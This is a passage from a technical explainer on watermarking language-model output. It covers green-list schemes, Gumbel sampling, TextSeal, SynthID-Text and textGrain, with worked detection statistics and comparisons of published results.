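At γ = 0.5, raising δ from 2 to 5 less than doubles the z-score but quadruples the added perplexity. Raising it further to 10 adds little to the z-score, probably because most tokens are already green. Ceppi and Sanchez regard values up to 2 as practical and call their effect on perplexity negligible. The increase at δ = 2 is 0.98, or 18% of the baseline, which seems a bit large to call negligible, though it is far less than the 74% increase at δ = 5.

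The z-scores also varied between texts, with a standard deviation of 1.63 at δ = 2. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 87% of the watermarked texts would pass a threshold of 4 at δ = 2, compared with about 26% at δ = 1.

Perplexity can also be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Ceppi and Sanchez tested a variant of KGW at δ = 10 that had lower perplexity than their own scheme. The variant's text scored 0.40 for diversity, compared with 0.70 for unwatermarked text and 0.62 for text from their scheme. They attribute the lower perplexity to repeated token patterns rather than to better writing.

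No single γ seems to be best. A token from a small green list is stronger evidence because chance would produce it less often, but it is also more likely that none of the suitable words is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got their best trade-offs with γ = 0.1. *VOW* (2026), which adds the same kind of bias in a different scheme, reports that very small and very large green lists made the trade-off more sensitive to δ. The settings recommended for KGW were not the best for VOW.

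Beam search can also make the watermark easier to detect. The program keeps several partial continuations and finally picks the one with the highest overall probability, which lets it find sentences where the green words also fit well. With eight continuations, the detection rate for OPT-1.3B at δ = 1 rose from 76.7% to 87.3%, and even strong watermarks raised perplexity only slightly. Chatbots usually sample one token at a time, so they would not get this benefit.

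### One green list for every position

Zhao and colleagues simplified the scheme by removing the window. In their version, Unigram, the key picks one green list, and the program uses it at every position in every text. The bias and the z-score formula stay the same. Unigram is more robust because changing a word no longer changes the list for the words after it. Zhao and colleagues proved that it withstands twice as many edits as KGW.

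A fixed list disadvantages the same words everywhere. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the model will favour "overcast" in every weather report it writes. If the list instead depended on a window of preceding words, the preference would change with those words.

The measured effect on text quality varies. Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked texts from LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.665 and 3.660. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison across several languages, using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text closely resemble each other. On a Mistral model that continued given passages, KGW averaged 0.947 and Unigram 0.747. Unigram's lowest score was 0.420, for Arabic, while KGW scored at least 0.879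 in every language.

Unigram also weakens the test. In ordinary text a few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, occur many times. With one fixed list, all the occurrences of a token have the same colour, so they are no longer separate coin tosses. If token v occurs c_v times, the variance of G under the null hypothesis is roughly

γ(1 − γ) Σ c_v²

instead of Tγ(1 − γ).

Suppose that in a 200-token passage one token occurs 12 times, two others occur 8 times each, and the remaining 172 tokens are all different. The sum of the squared counts is 144 + 64 + 64 + 172 = 444, so the standard deviation is √111 = 10.5 instead of 7.07. If 130 tokens are green, the green count is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. The p-value is about 0.002, roughly 200 times the value the usual formula gives.

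Zhao and colleagues recommend a threshold of 6 for Unigram, which leaves more room for such passages. They also prove a bound on false positives that accounts for repetition, but its constants are too large for short texts. For 200 distinct tokens, γ = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the guaranteed threshold is about 45, while a 200-token text can score at most 14.1, even if every token is green. A simpler remedy, which they discuss in an appendix, is to count each distinct token only once.

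Outsiders can more easily learn a green list that is fixed or depends on only a few preceding tokens, because the same preferences recur across many texts.

### A baseline for newer schemes

Researchers now use KGW mainly as a standard for comparison and as a starting point for variants. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) proposes a watermark for computer code and compares it with six existing methods, including KGW. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) tests a "near-tie" variant of KGW on four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The variant gave better text quality at the same detectability, but the improvement in perplexity was smaller on the largest model, where most methods did little damage.

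Other work adapts the scheme to models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model fills in tokens in varying order, so it may have to choose a token before the preceding one exists. The watermarking program then lacks the detector's usual window. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) uses an adapted KGW as a baseline. In one comparison, the baseline had detection rates of 42.0% and 56.5% at two settings, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of valid outputs fell from 62.8% without a watermark to about 54%.

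Ceppi and Sanchez reduce the computation that KGW requires. KGW shuffles the whole vocabulary for every token, which for Qwen3-8B means 151,936 entries. One variant also makes a token's colour depend on the token itself, so it needs a separate shuffle for each of 40 candidates. In their tests generating 128 tokens, this variant added 57% to the running time for a single request and 869% for a batch of 16. Their replacement gives each token its own keyed random number between 0 and 1 and makes the token green if the number is below γ. This adds less than 1% to the running time. The size of the green list now varies slightly, but each token is still green with probability γ, so the z-test works as before.

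Anthropic places Claude's watermark, which is not a green list, in a family of methods that go back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods leave the model's probabilities unchanged and change only the source of the random numbers.

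## Watermarks that replace the sampler's random numbers

Aaronson's method, which researchers usually call the Gumbel watermark, computes the sampler's random numbers from the key and the seeding window.

### Choosing the token

At each position, the program computes a keyed number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If p is the model's probability for a token, the program emits the token with the largest value of

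u^(1/p).

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 90% and "grey" 10%. If their keyed numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, their values are 0.5^(1/0.9) = 0.46 and 0.9^(1/0.1) = 0.35, so the program writes "overcast". If the keyed number for "overcast" were 0.3, its value would drop to 0.26 and the program would write "grey". An unlikely token can win, but usually only if its keyed number is close to 1.

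Over all possible keys, "grey" still wins exactly 10% of the time. To see why, take logarithms: the token with the largest u^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(u)/p. When u is uniform, −ln u behaves like the waiting time until an alarm that goes off at a random moment, after 1 minute on average. Dividing by p stretches the average wait to 1/p minutes. The tokens are therefore in a race, and the first alarm wins. The chance density for a token's alarm at time z is p e^(−pz), and the chance that all the others are still silent is e^(−(1−p)z), so

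P(token wins) = ∫ p e^(−pz) e^(−(1−p)z) dz = p ∫ e^(−z) dz = p,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Someone without the key cannot tell the keyed numbers from uniform ones, so to them a single token chosen this way looks like an ordinary draw.

Servers that sample by adding Gumbel numbers to the logits already run this race, because −ln(−ln u) has the Gumbel distribution.

### Scoring a passage

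The detector recomputes u for each token in the passage and checks whether the numbers are higher than chance would make them. Aaronson's score is

S = −Σ ln(1 − u).

A token with u = 0.5 adds 0.69, one with 0.9 adds 2.3, and one with 0.99 adds 4.6.

Under the null hypothesis, each u is uniform, so each term has mean and variance 1. The sum of T independent terms follows a Gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T, which gives an exact p-value.

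In watermarked text the average is higher. For an emitted token of probability p, the chance that u is below x is x^(1/p). At p = 0.5 this is x², the same as for the larger of two uniform numbers, and at p = 0.1 it is the same as for the largest of ten. The term then averages as much as the longest of 1/p waiting times. With n alarms running, the first goes off after 1/n minutes on average, the next 1/(n − 1) minutes later, and so on, until the last one takes another full minute. The total is the harmonic number

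H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

H(2) is 1.5, so a token chosen with probability 1/2 adds 1.5 on average. H(1) is 1, so a token with probability 1 adds 1 on average, the same as a token in unwatermarked text. The harmonic numbers have a standard extension that covers values of 1/p that are not whole numbers.

Over 100 choices between two equally likely tokens, the watermarked score averages 150, compared with 100 by chance and a standard deviation of 10, so the z-score is 5. A green list with δ = 2 would reach only 3.8 on the same choices, and it would need an unlimited δ to reach 5. The Gamma distribution gives a score of 150 a p-value of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 170,000. The normal curve would make the p-value 20 times too small.

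Uneven choices are much less informative:

| Each choice | Average term | Tokens needed for an average z-score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.50 | 100 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.26 | about 380 |
| 99% / 1% | 1.05 | about 10,700 |

The length of text needed to detect the watermark grows roughly with the inverse square of the entropy. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, credits Aaronson with proving that a length of this order is enough.

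The raw score also grows with length, so a single threshold is unsuitable for passages of different lengths. Bahri and Wieting (2024), in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, pooled texts of 25 to 250 tokens from a Mistral model and measured how often a watermarked text outscored an unwatermarked one. This happened 71.7% of the time with the raw sum and 97.9% of the time when they converted each sum to its Gamma probability.

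### What "distortion-free" promises

The proof above covers one token, averaged over keys. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls the Gumbel watermark distortion-free on that basis. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) says the watermark is not distortion-free, because the paper applies the term to whole texts. Under that definition, every complete answer must keep the probability the model would have given it, again averaged over keys.

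The Gumbel watermark fails this stricter test when a seeding window recurs, because the same window produces the same random numbers. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, for lists such as 20 movies, using a window of one token. Every item ended with the same comma or line break, so the sampler used the same random numbers to pick the start of every new item, and the lists became repetitive. Longer windows greatly reduced the repetition, but even a four-token window sometimes produced noticeably repetitive text.

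The program can also keep a record of the windows in the current answer and use ordinary random numbers when one repeats. This restores the guarantee for a single text, but it doesn't make the texts equally varied in practice. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, used this safeguard with four-token windows on general questions and found that 3.8% of windows in the Gumbel texts were repeats, compared with 1.8% for a green list.

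Even if no window ever repeats, the guarantee holds only on average over keys, and an operator may use one key for months. With the key fixed, the same prompt always returns the same text. A user can't notice this from one answer, but will after asking the chatbot to try again and getting the same text.

Bahri and Wieting measured the effect on answer quality by having a judge model compare sampled answers with greedy ones. A single ordinary sample won 49.6% of the time, and the best of three won 65.3%. With the Gumbel watermark, a single sample and the best of three both won 45.3% of the time, because all three samples were identical.

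### TextSeal's two keys

TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, restores some variety by using two secret keys. At each position the program picks the second key with probability α and the first key otherwise, then runs the usual race. Each key preserves the token's probability, so the mixture does too.

With the default α of 0.1, when two tokens are equally likely, two runs use different keys 18% of the time, and different keys lead to different tokens half the time. The runs therefore have a 9% chance of diverging at each such choice, and half of all pairs will have diverged after about eight of them.

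The detector cannot tell which key produced a given token. It computes both scores, s₁ and s₂, and adds up

(1 − α)s₁ + αs₂.

The wrong key contributes only noise. Sander and colleagues show that this multiplies the z-score by √(α² + (1 − α)²). In the example with 100 even choices, the z-score falls from 5 to 4.5 at α = 0.1 and to 3.5 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5, the detector needs twice as many tokens to reach the same z-score.

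The second key also reduces repetition. The team had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write mathematical solutions and discarded those that were wrong, unfinished or highly repetitive. They kept 48.0% of the unwatermarked solutions, 39.8% of those with the single-key Gumbel watermark and 47.0% of those with TextSeal.

On 400-token answers from Qwen3.5-27B, TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, at every level of variety tested. Detection was harder in a multilingual test with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers averaged 150 tokens. The detection rate was 63.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Human raters compared 6,000 pairs of these answers in five languages. They called 79% ties, preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs, and preferred the other answer in 620.

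Average accuracy over 12 benchmarks hardly changed. The exception was HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at one temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at another. The watermarked model had often left out a line that imports a needed definition. Sander and colleagues reran some of the benchmarks with other seeds and keys and attribute the differences to variation across seeds and keys. They may be right, but an operator has to pick a key. If many programs begin with the same three-token window, the chosen key could lead to the same omission in task after task, even if accuracy averaged over many keys does not fall.

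The watermark can also help a model's owner find out whether someone trained another model on its output. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the surviving TextSeal solutions, fed those solutions back to it, and scored its most likely token at each position. The new model had learned the key's bias toward certain tokens, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. This test pools more than a million predictions, so it is little guide to how easily anyone could detect the mark in a single answer from the new model.

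### A fixed sequence of random numbers

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the seeding window. Their watermark key is a long list of entries, each holding one random number for every token in the vocabulary. The first token of an answer uses one entry, the second token uses the next, and so on. The program starts at a random place in the list so that the same prompt can give different answers, and it returns to the beginning when it reaches the end.

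Since no entry in the list depends on the text, repeating a phrase doesn't cause the same random numbers to be reused. Averaged over keys, the whole answer has exactly the model's distribution, provided it is no longer than the list. In Bahri and Wieting's comparison, the best of three answers won 67.3% of the time, about the same as with ordinary sampling.

The detector isn't told where in the list an answer started, so it tries every position. For each one it adds up ln(1 − u), which is Aaronson's score with the sign reversed, and keeps the lowest total. A version for edited text also allows for inserted and deleted tokens. With that version, 35 tokens from OPT-1.3B or LLaMA-7B were typically enough for a p-value of 0.01 or less, even after random edits to 40% to 50% of them.

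Trying many positions gives chance more opportunities to produce a good match, so the Gamma distribution no longer applies. The detector instead repeats the whole search with T freshly generated random lists and computes

p-value = (1 + number of random lists that match at least as well) / (T + 1).

This test is valid for any text, but it is slow. With 5,000 random lists, the p-value cannot go below 0.0002, and a p-value of one in a million would take about a million searches.

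A list of 256 entries, the length used in most of the experiments, allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt, and someone who keeps sending the same prompt can expect a repeated answer after about 20 requests. A longer list gives more variety, but the search takes longer and finds more accidental matches, which makes detection slightly less sensitive. With the Gumbel rule, detection needed only 4 to 8 more tokens when the list grew from 64 entries to 4,096.

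Low entropy was a bigger problem. Only about a quarter of Alpaca-7B's responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, reached a p-value of 0.01. Alpaca's tokens had an average probability of 72%, compared with 41% for LLaMA-7B. A green list with δ = 2 did noticeably better on Alpaca because its bias made the model's text less predictable, which a distortion-free watermark cannot do.

### Undetectability

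The cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter standard. A tester without the key can send a model any number of prompts and tries to tell whether the model is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient tester beats chance by more than a negligible margin. Pseudorandom functions are defined by the same kind of test, with a function in place of the language model.

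A tester can detect the single-key Gumbel watermark by sending one prompt twice. Detecting TextSeal takes slightly longer, but is still possible because its answers to a given prompt can begin with at most two different tokens. The fixed list becomes detectable once the answers start to repeat.

All of these schemes reuse random numbers. After a given prompt, four tokens with one bit of entropy each allow only 16 typical windows, so windows are bound to repeat. As Kuditipudi and colleagues describe it, the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir replaces the window with a block that grows until its total surprise is large enough. Total surprise is the sum of −log₂ p over the block's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. The program then uses the block and the key to generate the random numbers for the next block. If each block contains 100 bits of surprise, two independent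 blocks match with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The scheme needs long text and is not robust to edits. At half a bit per token, a 100-bit block takes 200 tokens, and the first block has no earlier block to draw on, so a shorter answer would have no watermark. Changing any token in a block destroys the signal in the next block. Kuditipudi and colleagues also note that Christ and her co-authors ran no experiments.

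*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two newer constructions. One is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, and the other is the practical one, with varied output and fast detection. Combining provable undetectability and practicality in one scheme still seems difficult.

### Removing the bias from a green list

Christ, Gunn and Zamir write each token as a string of bits and choose one bit at a time, by comparing a keyed number with the model's probability for that bit. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary would need 18 bits per token. Xie and colleagues consider this impractical, and use a similar comparison to choose a colour instead:

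1. The key and the window determine a green list, as in KGW, and also a number ζ between 0 and 1.
2. The program adds up the model's probabilities for all green tokens. Call the total G.
3. If ζ is at most G, the program draws a green token, and otherwise a red one. In both cases it uses ordinary random numbers and the model's own proportions within that colour.

A green token comes up with probability G, as it would without a watermark, so the green list no longer biases the output. The technique is called maximal coupling because it makes draws from the model's own distribution match draws under the hard rule, which never picks red tokens, as often as possible.

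Counting green tokens is now useless, since there are no more of them than usual. The evidence is in how colour and ζ go together: green tokens appear where ζ is low and red ones where it is high. The detector takes ζ for each green token and 1 − ζ for each red one. By chance these values average 0.5. In watermarked text they average

(G² + (1 − G)²) / 2,

which is 0.25 when G is one half and 0.5 when G is 0 or 1. With 100 even choices between two tokens, both have the same colour about half the time, so the average is 0.375 and the z-score is 4.3, a little below the Gumbel watermark's 5. The gap widens when many tokens are plausible, because a colour conveys at most one bit.

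Xie and colleagues tested the method on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with 200 questions in each set. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Questions and window | Gumbel | Green list, δ = 1 | Maximal coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 2 tokens | 95.0% | 65.5% | 97.5% |
| Finance, 4 tokens | 95.5% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| General, 2 tokens | 100% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
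| General, 4 tokens | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

This scheme and Gumbel give about even results. That comparison is fairer than the one with the green list, which would have looked better with δ = 2. The scheme's advantage over Gumbel is that the same prompt can still lead to different answers, because the key determines only the colour.

### Getting more from the same text

The plain Gumbel sum can be improved without changing the watermark. Lattimore replaces −ln(1 − u) with a score that rises faster as u approaches 1:

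s(u) = min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − u)) − μ.

Here μ makes the average score zero for text without the watermark, and ε, which shrinks as the passage gets longer, limits how much one token can add. Between u = 0.9 and u = 0.99 the plain score doubles, while 1/√(1 − u) more than triples. The new score therefore gives more weight to unlikely tokens, which are chosen only when u is very high and are the best evidence in predictable text.

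In theory, the new score can need much less text than the plain sum. If every choice is between a likely token and a rare one, halving the rare token's probability roughly quadruples the length the plain sum needs, but only about doubles the length the new score needs. Lattimore also proves that if the next-token distributions are independent draws from a common source, no detector without access to the model can do much better.

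On real language, though, Lattimore found that the new score performed slightly worse than the plain sum, and suspects that the extra logarithmic and constant factors in its bounds are the cause. The structure of ordinary text may also contribute, because Lattimore's guarantee is no better than Aaronson's when a few open choices are scattered among forced tokens.

For such text, knowing where the open choices are helps more. If one token in ten is an even choice and the rest are forced, the plain sum needs about 10,000 tokens for a z-score of 5. A detector that scored only the open positions would need a passage of 1,000 tokens. TextSeal approximates this by running a model over the passage to estimate the entropy at each position, then giving high-entropy positions more weight. A compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered the median p-value from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, using 1.4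 gigabytes of memory. The 27-billion-parameter model that generated the text lowered it to 6 × 10⁻⁹, but needed 50 gigabytes.

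## SynthID-Text and textGrain, the watermarks in commercial use

In the Gumbel watermark, the key determines every choice the model leaves open, so a chatbot with one key gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. The watermarks in today's main chatbots also use keyed numbers, but they have a setting that adjusts how much the key controls each choice. Gemini and Claude use versions of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. ChatGPT uses textGrain, which OpenAI announced on October 5, 2026.

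### A tournament between tokens

SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. With a single round, it works like this:

1. A pseudorandom function combines the key with the seeding window and gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. Dathathri and colleagues call this number the token's g-value.
2. The program draws two candidates from the model's next-token distribution, using ordinary random numbers. Both draws may produce the same token.
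3. The candidate with the higher g-value wins. If they tie, the program picks one at random.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and the key gives "overcast" a g-value of 1 and "grey" a g-value of 0. "Grey" can win only if both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. A key that reversed the g-values would raise "grey" to 75% instead. If both words have the same g-value, their probabilities don't change.

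More generally, let G be the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. The round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − G, and that of every other token by 1 − G. The factor for any token averages exactly 1 over all possible keys, so the scheme is distortion-free for a single token.

The evidence is in the g-value of the winner. In text written without the key, g-values average 1/2. In watermarked text, two different candidates produce a winner with a 1 unless both have a 0, so their winner's average is 3/4. The chance that both candidates are the same token is Σp², and then the average stays at 1/2. Putting the two cases together gives

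E[g] = 1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4.

This is 0.625 for a 50/50 choice, 0.545 for 90/10, and about 0.505 for 99/1. Anthropic tells users that the watermark "isn't applied" where only one output is correct. The tournament needs no special rule for such cases, because both candidates are almost always the same token.

### Adding layers

One round gives a weak signal, so Dathathri and colleagues typically used 30 rounds, which they call layers, each with its own g-values. The winners of each layer compete in the next. A tournament with 30 layers would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, but the program doesn't have to draw them. At each layer, it multiplies every token's probability by 2 − G or 1 − G, and after the last layer it draws a single token from the final distribution.

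Each layer makes the choice of token less random, so the next layer can raise its average g-value by less. For an even choice between two tokens, the average g-value is 0.625 in the first layer, 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. The table shows the effect on detection over 100 such choices if the detector simply averages all the g-values. The last column is the chance that two runs with the same key and window pick different tokens. That chance is 50% without a watermark and zero with the single-key Gumbel method.

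| Layers | Average z-score | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 44% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 39% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 35% |
| 10 | about 5.0 | about 17% |
| 30 | about 4.3 | about 3% |

With 30 layers, the key controls an even choice almost completely, and the plain average is less sensitive than with ten layers because the last layers add nearly pure noise. When the model has dozens of plausible tokens, the later layers still affect which one is chosen. An operator therefore can't pick a number of layers that is best for every kind of text.

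### Averaging the g-values or weighing them

The simplest detector recomputes the g-values and takes their mean over all T tokens and m layers:

score = (1/mT) Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ).

Under the null hypothesis, each g-value is a fair coin toss, so their mean has an expected value of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√(mT)), and the binomial distribution gives a p-value. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a weighted mean that gives the early layers more weight, which reduces the noise from the late ones.

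SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector estimates how much more likely each g-value is in watermarked text than in other text. If q is the chance that the two candidates in a match were different tokens, a g-value of 1 multiplies the odds of a watermark by 1 + q/2, and a g-value of 0 multiplies them by 1 − q/2. When the model's probability is split evenly between two tokens, q is 1/2 in the first layer, so the factors are 1.25 and 0.75. When the split is 99/1, the factors are about 1.01 and 0.99, so the g-value barely changes the odds.

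The detector can't calculate q because it has neither the prompt nor the model. Instead, it estimates q for each layer from the token's g-values in earlier layers, using a formula that its developers fit to sample texts with and without the watermark. This lets it give more weight to the informative positions, but unlike the plain mean, it depends on samples. Its output is also different from the mean, because it is the probability that the passage has the watermark. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how common watermarked passages are among those tested.

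### What Google tested on live users

Dathathri and colleagues call the version with two candidates per match non-distortionary. A record of used windows extends this guarantee from single tokens to whole answers, as it does for the Gumbel watermark. If the program keeps that record across several answers, the answers become more varied, but the program marks fewer tokens.

The distortionary version puts three or more candidates into each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the model's average choices. Suppose two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and three candidates enter a single match. The rarer word wins 27.1% of the time when only it has a 1, and 0.1% of the time when only the more common word has a 1. Averaged over all keys, the rarer word's probability rises from 10% to 11.8%. With two candidates, it stays at exactly 10%.

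Google tested the non-distortionary version by sending part of Gemini's traffic to a watermarked model and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. Over nearly 20 million responses, the differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, human raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side and found no difference in quality.

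A test of that size makes a large average loss of quality unlikely. However, most users never rate an answer, and ratings of single answers can't show whether repeated requests produce less varied text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's answers, but its announcement gives no figures.

### textGrain's entropy budget

In SynthID-Text, the number of layers determines how much freedom the key takes away, but the exact amount has to be calculated. OpenAI's researchers set that amount directly. Xiang Li, the first author of their technical report, gave a simplified example in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). A model completing "The weather today is very" is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys give "warm" a 70% chance, and the other half give it 30%. Averaged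 over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but each key makes one of them more likely.

A 50/50 choice has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key has removed about 12% of the entropy at this position. The operator sets a limit on that share, called the entropy budget, β. The key has no influence at β = 0 and gains influence as β increases.

For each token, the program does the following:

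1. It uses the key and the seeding window to divide the vocabulary into B blocks, and adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
2. It fills a table with keyed random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. The table has one row per block and m columns.
3. It spreads the blocks' probabilities over the columns, putting as much as the budget allows into cells with high keyed numbers. Each row must add up to the block's probability and each column to 1/m.
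4. The key selects a column. The program draws a block in the proportions found in that column, and then a token from the block in the model's own proportions. Both draws use ordinary random numbers.

Li's example fits a table with two blocks and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block containing "warm" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Block containing "cold" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

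If the key selects column 1, "warm" has a chance of 0.35/0.5, or 70%. If it selects column 2, the chance is 30%. Without a watermark, every cell would contain 0.25, and an observer could learn nothing about the word from the column. The row totals ensure that each block keeps its original probability when averaged over the columns, so textGrain is distortion-free for a single token.

Mathematicians call this kind of table a coupling, and finding the best one is a problem in optimal transport, a field that began with the cheapest way to move piles of earth. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write the problem as choosing the table π that maximises

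Σ π(b, j) × G(b, j), subject to D(π) ≤ βH.

Here G(b, j) is the keyed number for block b and column j, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. D(π) measures how far block and column are from being independent in the table. It equals the number of bits of information the column provides about the token, so on average at least (1 − β)H of the entropy remains after the key is applied.

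That remaining entropy gives users different answers to a repeated prompt. In the 70/30 example, two runs with the same key pick different words 42% of the time, compared with 50% for unwatermarked text. With TextSeal's default setting, which uses two keys, they differ 9% of the time. A low budget therefore preserves nearly all the variety at each choice but weakens the evidence.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that no distortion-free watermark can yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A p-value of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits of evidence. If the key removes 0.12 bits of entropy at each even choice, an ideal detector would still typically need about 170 such choices to reach that p-value.

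textGrain's own detector is much like Aaronson's. It finds the block of each token and the keyed column, looks up the Gumbel number in that cell, and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1 that is uniform for text written without the key. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y), counting each window only once. The total again has a Gamma distribution under the null hypothesis, which gives an exact p-value.

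OpenAI also promised to open-source the technology and add detail to its technical report, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

### Where textGrain is harder to detect

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that in some texts the Gumbel watermark is detectable and textGrain is not, whatever detector anyone invents. Their result concerns very long texts in which the watermark is sparse. It uses three quantities:

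- n is the number of tokens the detector scores.
- ε is the share of those tokens that still have the watermark after editing.
- Δ is one minus the probability of the most likely token, so it is small when the text is nearly forced.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Gumbel watermark is detectable only if nε²Δ grows without limit as the text length n increases. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns and a fixed budget, the smaller quantity nε²Δ² must grow without limit. If ε shrinks like n^(−p) and Δ like n^(−q), the boundary of detectability is 2p + q = 1 for Gumbel and p + q = 1/2 for textGrain.

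Editing affects both schemes equally, because ε appears in the same way in each formula, but greater predictability affects textGrain more. If the probability of the most likely token rises from 99% to 99.9%, the text length needed for detection grows about tenfold with the Gumbel watermark and about a hundredfold with textGrain.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose a model writes a million tokens, and at each position one token has a probability of 99.99% and a single alternative has the rest. The alternative will appear about 100 times. The Gumbel watermark chooses it only when its keyed number is extraordinarily high, typically about as high as the highest of 10,000 random numbers. By chance, a million tokens would include about 100 with keyed numbers above 0.9999, but the watermarked text has clearly more, about 163.

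A textGrain table with four columns can't produce such extreme numbers. At best, the rare token lands in the column where its keyed number is the highest of four. That is weak evidence of a watermark, and a hundred such numbers can't be detected among a million ordinary ones.

The Gumbel method has this advantage only when the detector looks for the few extreme numbers. With Aaronson's plain sum, the average z-score on the million tokens would be only about 0.9, and the boundary is p + q = 1/2, the same as textGrain's. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that the simple sum reaches the boundary and that no other detector could extend it.

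They also built a small artificial scheme that removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain but remains detectable where textGrain does not. The loss comes from the limited number of columns, not the entropy budget. OpenAI could recover some of it by adding columns, but each token would then take longer to compute, and simply summing the token scores would miss part of the gain. For tables with more columns, the two researchers propose a different detector that uses the same scores but can pick up a signal concentrated in a few very high ones.

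The theorem says little about an ordinary 300-word answer, where the model has many fairly open choices. There the experiments are a better guide.

### Comparisons by competing companies

Rijo reports OpenAI's statement that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, and notes that the company published no figures for the comparison. Meta did publish some. Sander and colleagues generated 200-token answers with Qwen3.5-9B, adjusted each scheme so that repeated answers were equally varied, and measured detection rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

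| Watermark | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 perform too similarly to rank, given margins of error of 2 to 4 percentage points. They differ more under speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all at once, keeps those that pass and replaces the first that fails. The replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments. They have to come from a different distribution, and with the older methods they either lose the watermark or are watermarked with a different key, which dilutes the score.

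textGrain has its own procedure for speculative decoding, which raised its detection rate from 67% to 84%. It also accepted fewer drafted tokens, so each round of drafting and checking produced 5% less text. In addition, textGrain must solve its table after the model has computed the probabilities and before it can start on the next token. In Meta's implementation this took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token, and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version.

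TextSeal2 merges the numbers from its two keys into one and blends in fresh noise, so the detector no longer has to average a useful score with a useless one. It avoids losing the replaced tokens by reusing what is left of the race between the drafted tokens. In the alarm picture of the Gumbel method, once one alarm goes off, the others' remaining waiting times are as random as new ones, so the program can run a second race with them.

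Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) then reported results for Mistral's own scheme, which uses the Gumbel rule with a hidden set of keys, picked at random for each request. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 91% to 95% of 256-token watermarked outputs, more than SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 did with a similar loss of variety.

All three companies found that their own scheme did at least as well as the others. But each company knows best how to tune its own method, and each chose the models, the measure of variety, and how to run the competing schemes. It is probably safest to assume that the leading schemes perform about equally well for ordinary generation. Speculative decoding seems to matter more, but outsiders can't tell how any company's servers handle it.

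### The European marking duty

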